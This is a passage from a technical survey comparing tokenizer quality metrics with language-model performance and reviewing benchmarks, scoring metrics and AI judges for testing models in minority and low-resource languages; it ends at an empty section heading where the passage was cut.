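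Combining two metrics hardly improved predictions of model performance. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a regression for every pair of metrics. The adjusted R² (corrected for the number of predictors) never exceeded 0.09, and the second metric never added more than 0.04. Many metrics measure nearly the same property, so a second one often adds little information.

### A new metric that worked in one collection

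The team's own new metric shows how a promising result can fail to generalise. The U-statistic measures whether a token *w* is a natural unit of the language:

U(*w*) = min PMI + λ × min(H_left, H_right)

PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much more often two characters appear side by side than chance would predict, and the formula uses the lowest PMI of any adjacent pair in the token. The entropies H_left and H_right measure the variety of characters just before and just after the token. A token that ends in the middle of a word usually has few possible next characters, so its H_right is low. The weight λ is 4. A token made of the last letter of one word, a space and the word *of* would score badly because its characters belong to two different words.

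In the TokSuite models, the average U-statistic of the vocabulary correlated with overall performance more strongly than any earlier metric did, at −0.85 in English and −0.58 in Turkish. The metric's design implies a positive correlation, but models performed better when their tokens were less natural. In the VISTA models, the correlation was not significant in any language, and its sign varied. Lopardo and colleagues expect that tests on a few tasks in one language or model family will often produce significant results, but that few of these will hold in other settings.

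### Ranking 54 tokenizers without training them all

Meister and colleagues set a narrower problem. Given two tokenizers, *a* and *b*, which of the two models will have the lower bits per byte (BPB)? They measured compression rate, fertility, Rényi efficiency, vocabulary utilisation, the two rates of damaged characters, and the entropy of single tokens, pairs and triples. A logistic regression then turned the differences between the two tokenizers into a probability:

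P(*b* has the higher BPB) = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*), with *s* = *c* + Σ *w*ᵢ × (*m*ᵢ(*b*) − *m*ᵢ(*a*))

Here *m*ᵢ is the value of metric *i*, and the regression estimates the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *c* from tokenizers that already have models. Some of the 54 tokenizers are near-duplicates, so the team grouped them into 42 families. They held out one family at a time, fitted the weights on the rest, and checked the predicted order for every pair that included a held-out tokenizer.

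| Basis for the prediction | Correct pairs, text like the training mixture | Correct pairs, FLORES+ mean of 31 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common order | 60.1% | 56.5% |
| Nine metrics, one value per tokenizer | 70.0% | 73.5% |
| Nine metrics, measured separately in 31 languages | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Entropy of token pairs only, measured in 31 languages | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| BPB of a smaller trained model (17 tokenizers) | 86.8% | 87.5% |

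Most of the gain in prediction came from measuring each metric separately in every language. A single average per tokenizer hides which languages the vocabulary serves well. The per-language metrics predicted performance slightly better than training 0.22-billion-parameter models and ranking the tokenizers by how those models performed, although the two figures cover different sets of tokenizers. The entropy of token pairs alone predicted performance as well as all nine metrics together, but Meister and colleagues advise against choosing a metric after seeing the results.

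The method also works for single languages, putting 83% of pairs in the right order on average, from 74% in Czech to 88% in Tamil. The team left out every metric measured on the language being tested, so it ranked tokenizers for Tamil using only measurements in the 30 other languages. This probably works because the measurements together reveal the type of tokenizer, such as Unigram or a vocabulary trained only on English, and the regression has learned from similar tokenizers how well that type does. The method is useful for screening, but it does not show that raising any one metric makes a model better at Tamil.

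It also still requires trained models. The weights come from models the team had already trained with one architecture and one mixture of text. A developer with a different training setup would need a similar set of trained models or have to assume that the weights still apply.

### Rényi efficiency in the TokEval experiments

Meister had earlier compared the metrics with performance directly, using many of the same tokenizers. The main analysis used 29 tokenizers, one per family, to avoid counting near-duplicates. The table gives rank correlations across these tokenizers, with asterisks marking significant results. A higher value of the metric goes with a better model when the correlation is negative in the first two columns, because lower BPB is better, and when it is positive in the last two.

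| Metric | BPB, 31 trained languages | BPB, all 215 FLORES+ varieties | BLiMP (English grammar) | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi efficiency | −0.80* | −0.39 | −0.32 | 0.37 |
| Trigram entropy | −0.66* | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.48* |
| Compression rate | −0.51* | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Fertility | 0.22 | −0.57* | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.18 | −0.58* | −0.17 | −0.03 |

Rényi efficiency, which is high when a text uses the vocabulary evenly, had the strongest correlation in the study. But it is unsuitable as a target to optimise, because adding duplicate tokens raises it while making the model worse. The correlations with the two grammar tests were mostly weak.

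The results in the second column differ because the models had no training text in 184 of the 215 varieties. For these languages, tokenizers that fall back on short pieces tend to have lower BPB, so high fertility looks like an advantage. Choosing a tokenizer by this average would favour those that split unfamiliar languages most finely.

BLiMP scores correlated significantly (−0.51) with a metric of how well tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits, which has no obvious link to grammar. The correlation reflects the tokenizer algorithm, because the study's five Unigram tokenizers all score low on this metric and their models did especially well on BLiMP. When Meister removed one of the five, the correlation was no longer significant.

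Meister also tested whether the metrics could predict scores for two tokenizers from outside the experiment, Mistral-Nemo's and Llama 3's. Six of the eight predictions fell within their 90% intervals, but the intervals are wide. The regression predicted that Llama 3 would rank first among 40 tokenizers for BPB on text like the training mixture, but it ranked 21st. Tokenizers with similar scores are hard to rank by any method. Among the best 23 on this measure, 19 of the 22 gaps between neighbours were smaller than the usual difference between two training runs with the same tokenizer. Meister therefore recommends using the metrics to discard clearly bad candidates and further training runs to choose among the rest.

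### A change of unit that reversed a correlation

Meister computed the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality between languages, twice for the same 29 tokenizers, once from tokens per line of FLORES+ and once from tokens per byte of ordinary, non-parallel web text.

| BPB averaged over | Gini from tokens per line | Gini from tokens per byte |
|---|---|---|
| All 215 FLORES+ varieties | −0.58, significant | +0.38, not significant |
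| 31 trained languages | +0.18, not significant | +0.62, significant |

Under the first version, unequal tokenizers appear to give better predictions across the full set of languages. Under the second, that relationship disappears, and unequal tokenizers appear to do worse among the trained languages.

The two versions can disagree about which tokenizer is fair. For example, one hypothetical tokenizer might use 40 tokens for an average FLORES+ sentence in Chinese (124 bytes), German (159 bytes) and Bengali (356 bytes), while another always puts four bytes in each token.

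| Invented tokenizer | Chinese tokens | German tokens | Bengali tokens | Gini per sentence | Gini per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens per sentence | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Equal bytes per token | 31 | 40 | 89 | 0.24 | 0 |

The per-byte version gives a perfect score to the tokenizer that needs almost three times as many tokens for Bengali as for Chinese, and a worse score to the one that needs the same number for every language. This may also explain the +0.62 for the trained languages, since parity-aware tokenizers had relatively high BPB and the per-byte version would score them as unequal.

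When Meister switched to web text, the significance of 7 of the study's 98 correlations changed. Meister also changed the unit, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. The unit is the more likely cause, because five of the seven correlations involve metrics whose unit had changed. Meister considers the version based on parallel lines more representative.

### TokLens: no correlation in English, a strong one across languages

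Chiu compared the TokLens metrics with published scores instead of training new models. The English comparison covered 22 models and six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. The strongest correlation was −0.38, between average fertility and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but it was not significant after correction for the 77 comparisons. After Chiu accounted for model size, every correlation was weaker than 0.3.

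This is only weak evidence that tokenizers do not matter in English. Large models tend to have both better tokenizers and higher scores, and English tokenizers differ little. In the seven models that Chiu examined most closely, the single-token retention rate (STRR), the share of words kept whole, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

Across languages the result was very different. Chiu fitted a mixed-effects regression to the scores of those seven models in 11 languages from MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro. This type of regression estimates one common slope for a metric but gives each group of observations, such as all the scores of one model, its own baseline. The slope therefore reflects differences within the groups, and the choice of groups determines what the regression compares.

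Scores rose by 5.7 points for each standard deviation of STRR, an estimate 18.5 times its standard error. Chiu grouped the data by model, so the slope mainly compares languages. English and French have high STRR and high scores, while Hindi is low on both. English and French also have far more training text, so the regression can't separate the tokenizer's contribution to the gap from that of the training text. Using the number of Wikipedia articles as a rough substitute for the amount of training text lowered the estimate only to 4.3 points. Wikipedia is a small part of these models' training text, though, and the developers have not published the mixture for each language.

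Chiu then examined the five sizes of Qwen2.5, which share a tokenizer and a training mixture. For each tenfold increase in parameters, English scores rose by 34.9 points and Hindi scores by 25.8. Across the 11 languages, this gain had a rank correlation of 0.91 with STRR, or 0.78 after accounting for Wikipedia size. Larger models therefore gained more in languages that Qwen's vocabulary covers well, but these are probably also the languages with the most text in its training data. Chiu calls this a controlled experiment, but it does not vary the tokenizer, so it cannot show whether a different one would have helped Hindi.

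A direct test would compare different tokenizers in the same language. Chiu has only seven models for this, which Chiu considers too few. Chiu also reports a significant relationship between scores and the parity ratio, but that result relies on ratios that appear to contain a calculation error.

### Predicting text and performing tasks

The two main studies differ most clearly in the outcome they used. Meister and colleagues ranked tokenizers by BPB, while Lopardo and colleagues compared them mostly by task scores. Meister and colleagues also ran their 54 models on several tasks, so the outcome can be changed while everything else stays the same. The last column shows how many correlations were significant among all combinations of nine metrics and the languages covered.

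| Outcome | Languages | Score from guessing | Range of scores | Significant correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPB on FLORES+ | 31 | – | – | 104 of 279 (37%) |
| MultiBLiMP, grammar | 24 | 50% | 67% to 100% | 67 of 216 (31%) |
| XNLI, inference | 13 | 33% | 32% to 51% | 16 of 117 (14%) |
| XCOPA, causes and effects | 7 | 50% | 47% to 59% | 3 of 63 (5%) |
| TokSuite's own test, general knowledge | 4 | 25% | 21% to 68% | 2 of 36 (6%) |

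The metrics predicted MultiBLiMP scores about as well as they predicted BPB, since MultiBLiMP only compares sentence probabilities and is therefore close to text prediction. On tests that require inference or knowledge, the relationships mostly disappeared. BPB itself was a poor guide to these tests. Its correlation with the average score was −0.31 for XNLI, −0.52 for XCOPA and −0.05 for the TokSuite test. A metric can therefore predict BPB well but be of little use for predicting whether a model can answer questions.

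This explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Lopardo and colleagues also used grammar tests, and correlations with those tests changed direction too, as with the frequency slope.

### Models that can barely do the tasks

Small models score close to guessing on many benchmarks, and the differences between such scores are largely chance, which no metric could predict. Most of Lopardo and colleagues' models have 350 million parameters or fewer, so this could have hidden real relationships between tokenizer metrics and performance.

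The results were qualitatively the same when they left out the tasks on which many models scored near chance, so near-chance scores are unlikely to be the main reason for their negative result. Such scores are a better explanation for the last rows of the table above. In XCOPA, for example, the uncertainty from having only 500 questions per language was at least as large as the variation between training runs.

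Test size matters even when a model does well. MultiBLiMP has only 21 sentence pairs for Bengali, so one more correct answer raises the score by almost five points. Bengali scores ranged from 67% to 100% across the 54 tokenizers, and much of that range could be due to chance.

### Comparing within one language or across languages

A relationship that holds within every language can nearly vanish when a researcher pools the languages. Suppose three tokenizers have fertilities of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 in English and 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 in Turkish. In each language, the scores are evenly spaced and rise as fertility falls, so the correlation is −1. If the researcher standardises the scores by language but not the fertilities, then pools all six points, the correlation is only −0.16.

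Lopardo and colleagues describe standardising the scores in this way but not the metrics, so their pooled correlations may understate the relationships within languages. Their results for single languages and collections do not have this problem, but they also varied between collections.

Meister found the same effect with real data. Fertility did not correlate significantly with average BPB across the 29 tokenizers. But in a mixed-effects regression that grouped the data by language, fertility had the largest slope of any metric, with BPB rising by 0.018 for each standard deviation of fertility. Meister and colleagues found that, in the larger set of 54, eight of the nine metrics had significant slopes, but the best single metric, the rate of split characters, explained only 21% of the variation within languages on FLORES+.

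A common slope can also be wrong for a particular language. Rényi efficiency correlated strongly with BPB in Greek (−0.72) but hardly at all in Tamil (+0.17). Four metrics correlated significantly with BPB in Tamil, but three of them (compression rate, unigram entropy and fertility) did so in the opposite direction from the average. Models whose tokenizers encoded Tamil in fewer tokens tended to perform worse, which agrees with the team's experiment in which a larger Tamil vocabulary raised BPB. Tamil was among the languages with the least training text, so a developer who applied the average relationship to a similar language could choose the wrong tokenizer.

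As in the TokEval experiments, most metrics also reversed direction when the average included languages with no training text, although Rényi efficiency did not.

### Equal tokens, unequal text

All 54 models trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose tokenizers compress text better trained on more text. Any metric related to compression could seem to predict performance for that reason alone.

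Meister and colleagues estimated the size of this advantage by comparing models that differed only in how much text they were trained on. Doubling the text lowered BPB by about 0.013 to 0.028, depending on which models they used for the estimate. The gap between the best and worst tokenizers in their experiments was 0.046, so differences in the amount of text can matter. They then adjusted every model's BPB for the amount of text and refitted the regressions, once for each of four estimates.

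| Metric | Estimates under which the slope remained significant |
|---|---|
| Fertility, bigram entropy, trigram entropy, split characters, boundary crossing | All four |
| Rényi efficiency | Three |
| Unigram entropy | Two |
| Compression rate | One |

Compression rate, the traditional measure of tokenizer quality, was the least robust of these metrics. Meister and colleagues suggest that the link between compression and performance in earlier studies may reflect differences in the amount of training text. Within single languages, about three-fifths of the significant correlations remained significant after the adjustment, and roughly one in ten changed sign, mostly in Thai, Hungarian and Chinese.

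A tokenizer that compresses well lets a model train on more text if the developer has plentiful text and a fixed computing budget. A developer who has little text in a language will normally use all of it, whatever the tokenizer, so the advantage largely disappears. The VISTA models resemble this second case, because each trained for a set number of passes over a fixed collection of text. The metrics predicted little about their performance, but VISTA differs from the 54-tokenizer study in too many other ways to attribute this to the amount of text.

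### One training recipe or several

The two studies also used the metrics differently. Meister and colleagues learned separate weights for their own models and applied them to new tokenizers under the same recipe, while Lopardo and colleagues looked for relationships that hold across three collections with different recipes. Within TokSuite, most correlations with *average* performance had largely the same direction across languages, but the relationships did not hold from one collection to another.

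A developer planning to train a large model can use the first result. They could train small models with a few dozen tokenizers under the planned recipe, use the results to fit the metric weights, and then screen many more candidates with little compute. A researcher judging an existing model's tokenizer from its metrics has no such set of models, and the evidence from Lopardo and colleagues applies directly. Neither team fitted weights on one set of models and tested them on another, which would show how well a ranking holds when the recipe changes.

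## How is a model's own ability in a minority language tested?

Tests of a model's ability in a language range from asking the model whether it supports the language to giving it exam questions on local history and medicine. Passing an easy test proves little about whether the model would pass a harder one. A model can list a language as supported when it cannot write it, or recognise correct grammar in a language that it translates badly.

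### What a model lists and what it can write

No major provider publishes a full list of the languages its models support. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) asked Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.6 to list the languages they support, using 20 English wordings of the request. Each model then had to write a sentence in every language it had listed, and GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text, checked the sentences.

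The lists depended heavily on the wording of the request. Over the 20 requests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187 languages at least once, Llama named 183 and Gemini named 18. Llama's lists ranged from one language to 183. GlotLID confirmed 134 of Llama's languages, but only English appeared under all 20 wordings.

The same five models then worked in 203 languages. They wrote short stories, talked with a language learner, translated to and from English, and wrote Python code from a description. Most prompts let them say they could not do the task, but in most cases they answered more than 94% of the time, and the answers were often wrong. GPT-5.4 translated best, with average scores of 45.5 into English and 35.4 out of it on chrF++, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation.

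In a test of longer writing in 141 languages, all five models stayed in the requested language for the best-resourced class in Joshi and colleagues' classification. They differed most in the two lowest classes, where Gemini, which had the shortest list of declared languages, did best. Mukherjee and colleagues call declared support consistently too optimistic, which holds for the long lists, but Gemini could write languages that its list left out.

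Answering in the right language shows only weak ability, and the check for it makes errors. On authentic text in 201 languages, GlotLID returned the exact language code for 81.4% of samples, so a model that always wrote in the right language would still score well below 100% if an exact match were required. Machine translation of the prompts added noise, with an estimated quality of 0.49 for languages in the lowest resource class and 0.82 for those in the second highest. Prompt quality correlated modestly with success, at 0.34 or less, so bad prompts explain only part of the gap.

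### Words

*ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) tests whether a model knows individual words. It has four tasks, built from dictionaries, web text and parallel sentences. Each task runs into English to test comprehension and out of English to test generation, which makes eight subtasks.

| Task | Languages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a word | 2,746 | Malay *ujan*: the model answers "rain" and scores 1 |
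| Translate a word shown in a sentence | 525 | "Win" into Basque: the model answers *ganar*, which is Spanish, and scores 0 |
| Predict the next word of a translation | 211 | After a Dyula sentence and the words "During his trip, Iwasaki", the model gives "ran" a probability of 0.567, which is the score |
| Translate a sentence, scored word by word | 211 | An Occitan sentence of nine words: the model scores on seven |

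The model translated the Occitan sentence *Los trabalhadors devon sovent obtenir l'aprobacion de sos superiors* as "Workers often need to obtain their superiors' approval". The reference translation is "Workers must often get their superiors' approval". The program accepts "obtain" as a synonym of "get", but gives no credit for *devon* ("must"), although "need to" conveys it, or for *de* ("of"), which has no separate word in the English. The translation is good but scores 78% as a result.

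A language's score is the average over its words, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. The six models tested were open, with roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters, and none was newer than Llama 3.1 from 2024. The best, aya-101, led on five of the eight subtasks. All the models understood words better than they produced them. The scoring program probably widens this gap, because it accepts synonyms in English but has no synonym dictionaries for the other languages.

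Scores on the simplest task, word translation, correlated strongly with BLEU scores for translating whole sentences, at 0.87 into English and 0.77 from English. Chang and Bafna therefore propose word translation as a substitute where no parallel text exists. They could check the correlation only in languages that FLORES+ covers, so it is untested in the languages that need the substitute. The main dictionary source, PanLex, is also noisy for many languages, and errors in its entries are counted as the model's mistakes.

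### Grammar

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), the grammar test from the tokenizer experiments, covers 101 languages. It tests only whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject, using 121,305 sentence pairs that programs generated from annotated text. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflection. A Catalan pair could be *Les nenes canten* ("The girls sing") and the incorrect *Les nenes canta* ("The girls sings"). Random guessing would score 50%.

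Small models can do very well on this test. The Goldfish models, which have about 125 million parameters and are each trained on a single language, beat every larger multilingual model in Welsh (99.4%), Northern Sami (96.9%) and Wolof (97.0%), among other languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes the test as fairly simple because the Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages.

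Models score lower on a harder test. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests them on words such as the English "anyone", which fits "She didn't see anyone" but not "She saw anyone". Six models averaged 86.4% in Icelandic on MultiBLiMP and 66.7% on the new pairs. One of them, EuroLLM, scored only 6.4%, so it consistently preferred the wrong sentence. Without EuroLLM, the drop shrinks from about 20 points to 11. The new Icelandic test has only 47 pairs, so each pair is worth about two points.

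In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) sorted MultiBLiMP's languages by how much text they have in Common Crawl. They tested the largest models of six open families, the newest being Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The table gives accuracy in percent when the program compares the probabilities of the two sentences. Base models have only learned to predict text, while post-trained models have also learned to follow instructions and chat.

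| Common Crawl tokens | Languages | Examples | Six base models, average | Gemma 4, base | Gemma 4, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic | 65.3 | 68.6 | 61.1 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Welsh, Breton, Gujarati | 83.2 | 88.2 | 77.0 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | Dutch, Turkish | 93.9 | 97.8 | 87.0 |
| Over 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian | 97.9 | 98.9 | 91.8 |

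The lowest group includes Gothic and other languages that nobody speaks any more, so its average is not a good estimate for living minority languages.

Chen and Jumelet conclude that post-training harms low-resource languages the most. In raw points, the average loss is smallest in the lowest-resource group, at 2.8 compared with 3.3 in the highest. But the lowest group started closer to chance, so its loss is 18% of its margin above guessing, compared with 7% for the highest group. Some of the loss may come from the format, because only the post-trained models were given the sentences inside a chat template.

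The method of questioning matters even more for some models. The base version of Llama 3 scored 80.9% when the program compared the probabilities of two sentences, but 54.5% when the prompt showed both sentences and asked which was correct. A researcher using only the second method would conclude that the model knows almost no grammar. A short introduction in the tested language, equivalent to "This is a sentence in German", raised the average score of the six base models from 81.9% to 84.0%.

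### Tasks

Task benchmarks test whether a model can perform tasks in the language. In natural language inference, for example, the model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is "The clinic opens at eight", then "The clinic is open at seven" contradicts it and "The clinic has two doctors" does neither. To answer reliably, the model has to understand both sentences.

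*mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) combines datasets that people wrote, translated or labelled, and excludes machine-translated ones. Africa had the widest gaps on several tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 64.2% on inference in African languages and 83.6% in those of western, northern and southern Europe. In reading comprehension, it scored 77.0% and 87.2%. The benchmark also covers speech in over 100 languages. Its speech tasks matter for languages that people seldom write. Gemini correctly identified the topic of a spoken sentence 68.5% of the time in African languages and 82.1% in the European group.

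*GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a program that runs 22 existing benchmarks with a common set of language codes. It can give instructions in the tested language instead of English, and it can test translation directly between languages such as Finnish and Vietnamese. Its claim to cover over 1,500 languages depends on one dataset, in which models classify Bible verses, while its summarisation test covers 44.

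*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that adds popular new models automatically. A model's score in a language is the mean of its rescaled results in translation, topic classification, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness. The leaderboard is useful for a first look, but it samples only ten questions per model, task and language. Two models that can each answer half of all questions would differ by 20 points or more on a task about half the time by chance. Google Translate produced the knowledge questions for 61 languages and the mathematics questions for 73, so its errors can lower a model's score.

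| | mSTEB | GlotEval | AI Language Proficiency Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest task | Topics, 205 languages | Bible verses, 1,507 languages | Translation, 200 languages |
| Knowledge or reading questions | 122 languages | 42 languages | About 100 languages |
| Origin of test items | People only | 22 existing benchmarks | People, or machine translation where no human version exists |
| Models | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B | EMMA-500 and Llama 2 in a demonstration | Updated daily |

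### Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur in depth

Broad benchmarks mostly translate the same content into every language, so they miss knowledge specific to one community. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CMiLBench, a benchmark for three minority languages of China with 24,663 items across 17 tasks. About 57% of the items were translated from Chinese benchmarks and corrected line by line by experts, and 11% come from older minority-language datasets. The remaining 32% come from local material, including official language exams and texts on history, folklore and traditional medicine.

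The team tested 14 models with instructions in Standard Chinese. The table shows scores out of 100 for some of these models. Foundation tasks include reading, inference and mathematics, while knowledge tasks cover local language, culture and specialist subjects.

| Model | Tibetan: foundation / knowledge | Mongolian: foundation / knowledge | Uyghur: foundation / knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 71.5 / 66.8 | 64.6 / 48.2 | 68.0 / 66.1 |
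| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3 / 52.5 | 42.5 / 32.2 | 65.5 / 57.5 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 60.0 / 36.4 | 30.4 / 16.0 | 67.4 / 58.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 51.6 / 38.4 | 38.7 / 28.2 | 55.1 / 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.5 / 29.2 | 26.6 / 16.1 | 46.2 / 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 / 21.6 | 24.0 / 15.1 | 33.2 / 26.6 |
| Average of 14 | 44.2 / 32.1 | 31.7 / 19.9 | 46.9 / 39.1 |

Models scored 11.4 to 13.9 points lower on questions about local knowledge than on translated general-knowledge questions. A benchmark of only translated questions would therefore make the models look more useful to these communities than they are. Mongolian, tested in the traditional vertical script, was the hardest language in every category.

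A third category, on safety, is harder to interpret. Mistral 7B scored 25.4 on the Uyghur foundation tasks but 68.6 on safety, close to Claude's 69.8. A model that understands little Uyghur can apparently still pass many of the safety questions. The team assigned the benchmark's five difficulty levels according to how well these same 14 models did, so the fall in scores from the easiest level to the hardest follows from how the levels were defined.

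### English is not always the best-understood language

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) compares three models with native speakers in 12 languages. One item is the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", followed by the question whether Mary deceived Lucy, to which the correct answer is yes. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers for seven of the languages.

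| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Italian | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Catalan | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| English | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Turkish | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Greek | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Japanese | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

English ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3, and was level with the top languages for Grok-3. Catalan, a minority language in Spain with far less text than English, was clearly ahead of English for GPT-4o, so having less text does not always mean lower comprehension.

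Accuracy was higher in languages that resemble Spanish, which would explain the Catalan result. But the team added distance from Spanish to the analysis because Spanish had come out on top, so they tested the explanation on the same data that led them to it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study covers only one kind of question.

### How programs score the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score in any language because the program only checks which option the model chose. Translations and free text are harder to score. BLEU counts the words and word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, while chrF++ mostly counts shared letter sequences. If the reference contains the Turkish *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") and the model writes *evlerinizde* ("in your houses"), BLEU counts no match for that word. Eight of the ten letter pairs match, so chrF++ gives partial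 credit even though the meaning has changed.

BLEU also depends on how a program divides text into words, which disadvantages some languages. Pomerenke and colleagues instead use spBLEU, which first splits all text with one tokenizer trained equally on the FLORES+ languages. A translation's score therefore still depends on a tokenizer, though one separate from the model under test.

Learned metrics use a language model to compare meanings. COMET predicts the rating a person would give, and BERTScore measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two texts are. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) checked both kinds of metric against native speakers. Hausa has about 58 million speakers and Fongbe, a language of West Africa, about 2.3 million.

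COMET ranked Qwen2.5-7B first of four systems in Fongbe, although that system's BLEU score was 0.53 and the team had considered its output too poor to show to human raters. BERTScore gave all systems between 0.83 and 0.88 in both Fongbe and Hausa. The model that BERTScore used represented any two texts in the same language as almost identical (similarity above 0.99), so its scores barely separated good translations from bad ones. Hausa was among that model's training languages, so a metric can fail even in a language its model was trained on.

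The older metrics did somewhat better. In Fongbe, BLEU and chrF++ ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first, as the raters did. In Hausa, all the automatic metrics ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first, while the raters preferred GPT-4o Mini. Adjovi and colleagues recommend chrF++ as the main metric, but their data barely support this. Their published chrF++ scores for Hausa rank the systems Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o Mini, while the raters ranked them GPT-4o Mini, Claude, Gemini. That is a rank correlation of −0.5, not the 0.5 that the paper reports. With only three systems and 50 rated sentences per language, none of the study's correlations is strong evidence.

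The reference translations can also be wrong, in which case a model would lose points for translating correctly. In a sample of 50 Fongbe references, the team found corrupted characters and one text in romanised Chinese, and rated the average quality at 2.94 out of 5.

*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports the opposite ranking of metrics. COMET and MetricX, another learned metric, agreed with human judges much better than chrF++ did, and BLEU's agreement with the judges was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto. Esperanto takes most of its vocabulary from European languages, which may be why metrics trained mainly on those languages work for it. No metric is therefore safe to use for a new language until it has been checked against speakers' ratings of a sample.

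### AI models as judges

For open-ended questions, researchers increasingly ask a strong model to judge the answers. A judge that reads the language badly may give high marks to fluent nonsense. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-processing research and found 650 papers on AI judges, of which only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of these 33 relied on one judge model, and many did not check its verdicts against human judgments in every language they covered.

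One way to test an LLM judge is to give it the same content in several languages, since its verdict should not change. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with five parallel datasets. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was significantly lower for low-resource languages. Larger judges and those with multilingual training were no more consistent.

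CMiLBench gives a more favourable result. Li and colleagues compared AI scores with those of human experts on 450 answers, and the correlations were 0.77 for Tibetan, 0.76 for Mongolian and 0.78 for Uyghur. More than 84% of the scores were within one point of each other, a generous margin on a scale from 0 to 5. The two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, ranked the tested models in the same order.

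Both judges were among the models being tested, and earlier research found that judges tend to favour their own output. A Gemini model had also drafted the questions on local culture before people corrected them. This could inflate the scores on the open questions, but it probably doesn't explain why Gemini came first, since it also led on the foundation tasks, which have fixed answers. The two results on AI judges are compatible, because a judge can rank models well within one language and still apply a different standard in another.

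### Why a low score does not point to the tokenizer

Scores can differ widely even when the tokenizer stays the same. CMiLBench tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 with the same vocabulary, and the larger scored 44.5 on the Tibetan foundation tasks while the smaller scored 31.9. Gemma 4 lost 9.5 points on MultiBLiMP after post-training, and Llama 3 lost 26 when the question took a different form.

Comparisons between languages don't isolate the effect of tokenization either. A language that breaks into many tokens usually also has little training text, and often a rare script, machine-translated test questions and an unreliable metric. Li and colleagues found that scores rose with the amount of text a language had in two large web collections, but with only three languages they could not separate this effect from those of script or vocabulary. Moskvina and colleagues name tokenization as one possible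 cause of the differences they found, but their main analysis includes no measure of it. The Goldfish models beat much larger models in Welsh, but the two groups differ in vocabulary and training text as well as size.

A low score in a language with a high token premium is therefore a reason to investigate the tokenizer. Confirming that the tokenizer caused it would require comparing models that differ only in their tokenizers, but the ones Meister and colleagues trained were too weak for most of these tests.

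## Which languages and varieties do the tests leave out?

Most of the tools and tests described so far cover 3% or less of the world's languages. Khanna and Li count 7,613 documented languages, and Chang and Bafna put the number of written ones at more than 3,800. The table compares the main resources with both totals.

| Resource | What it provides | Languages | Share of documented languages | Share of written languages |
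|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokLens | Token counts on Wikipedia text | 15 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| TokEval | Widest set of tokenizer metrics | 31 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| MorphScore | Words divided at the stem | 70 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| MultiBLiMP | Grammar test | 101 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| FLORES+ | Parallel sentences | 215 varieties | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| ChiKhaPo | Word translation | 2,746 | 36% | 72% |

Some of these shares are slightly too high because FLORES+ has several entries for some languages and MultiBLiMP includes extinct ones such as Gothic. The ChiKhaPo figure applies only to its two word-translation subtasks. TokLens and TokEval also accept text in other languages, but the published results give researchers nothing to compare a new language with. The largest languages appear in nearly every resource, so the share of speakers covered is much higher than the share of languages.

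Leaving out small languages probably makes tokenizers look fairer than they are. Languages with little text tend to have high token premiums, so an average premium or a Gini coefficient over the tested languages is likely to be too low.

### 51 benchmarks and 219 languages

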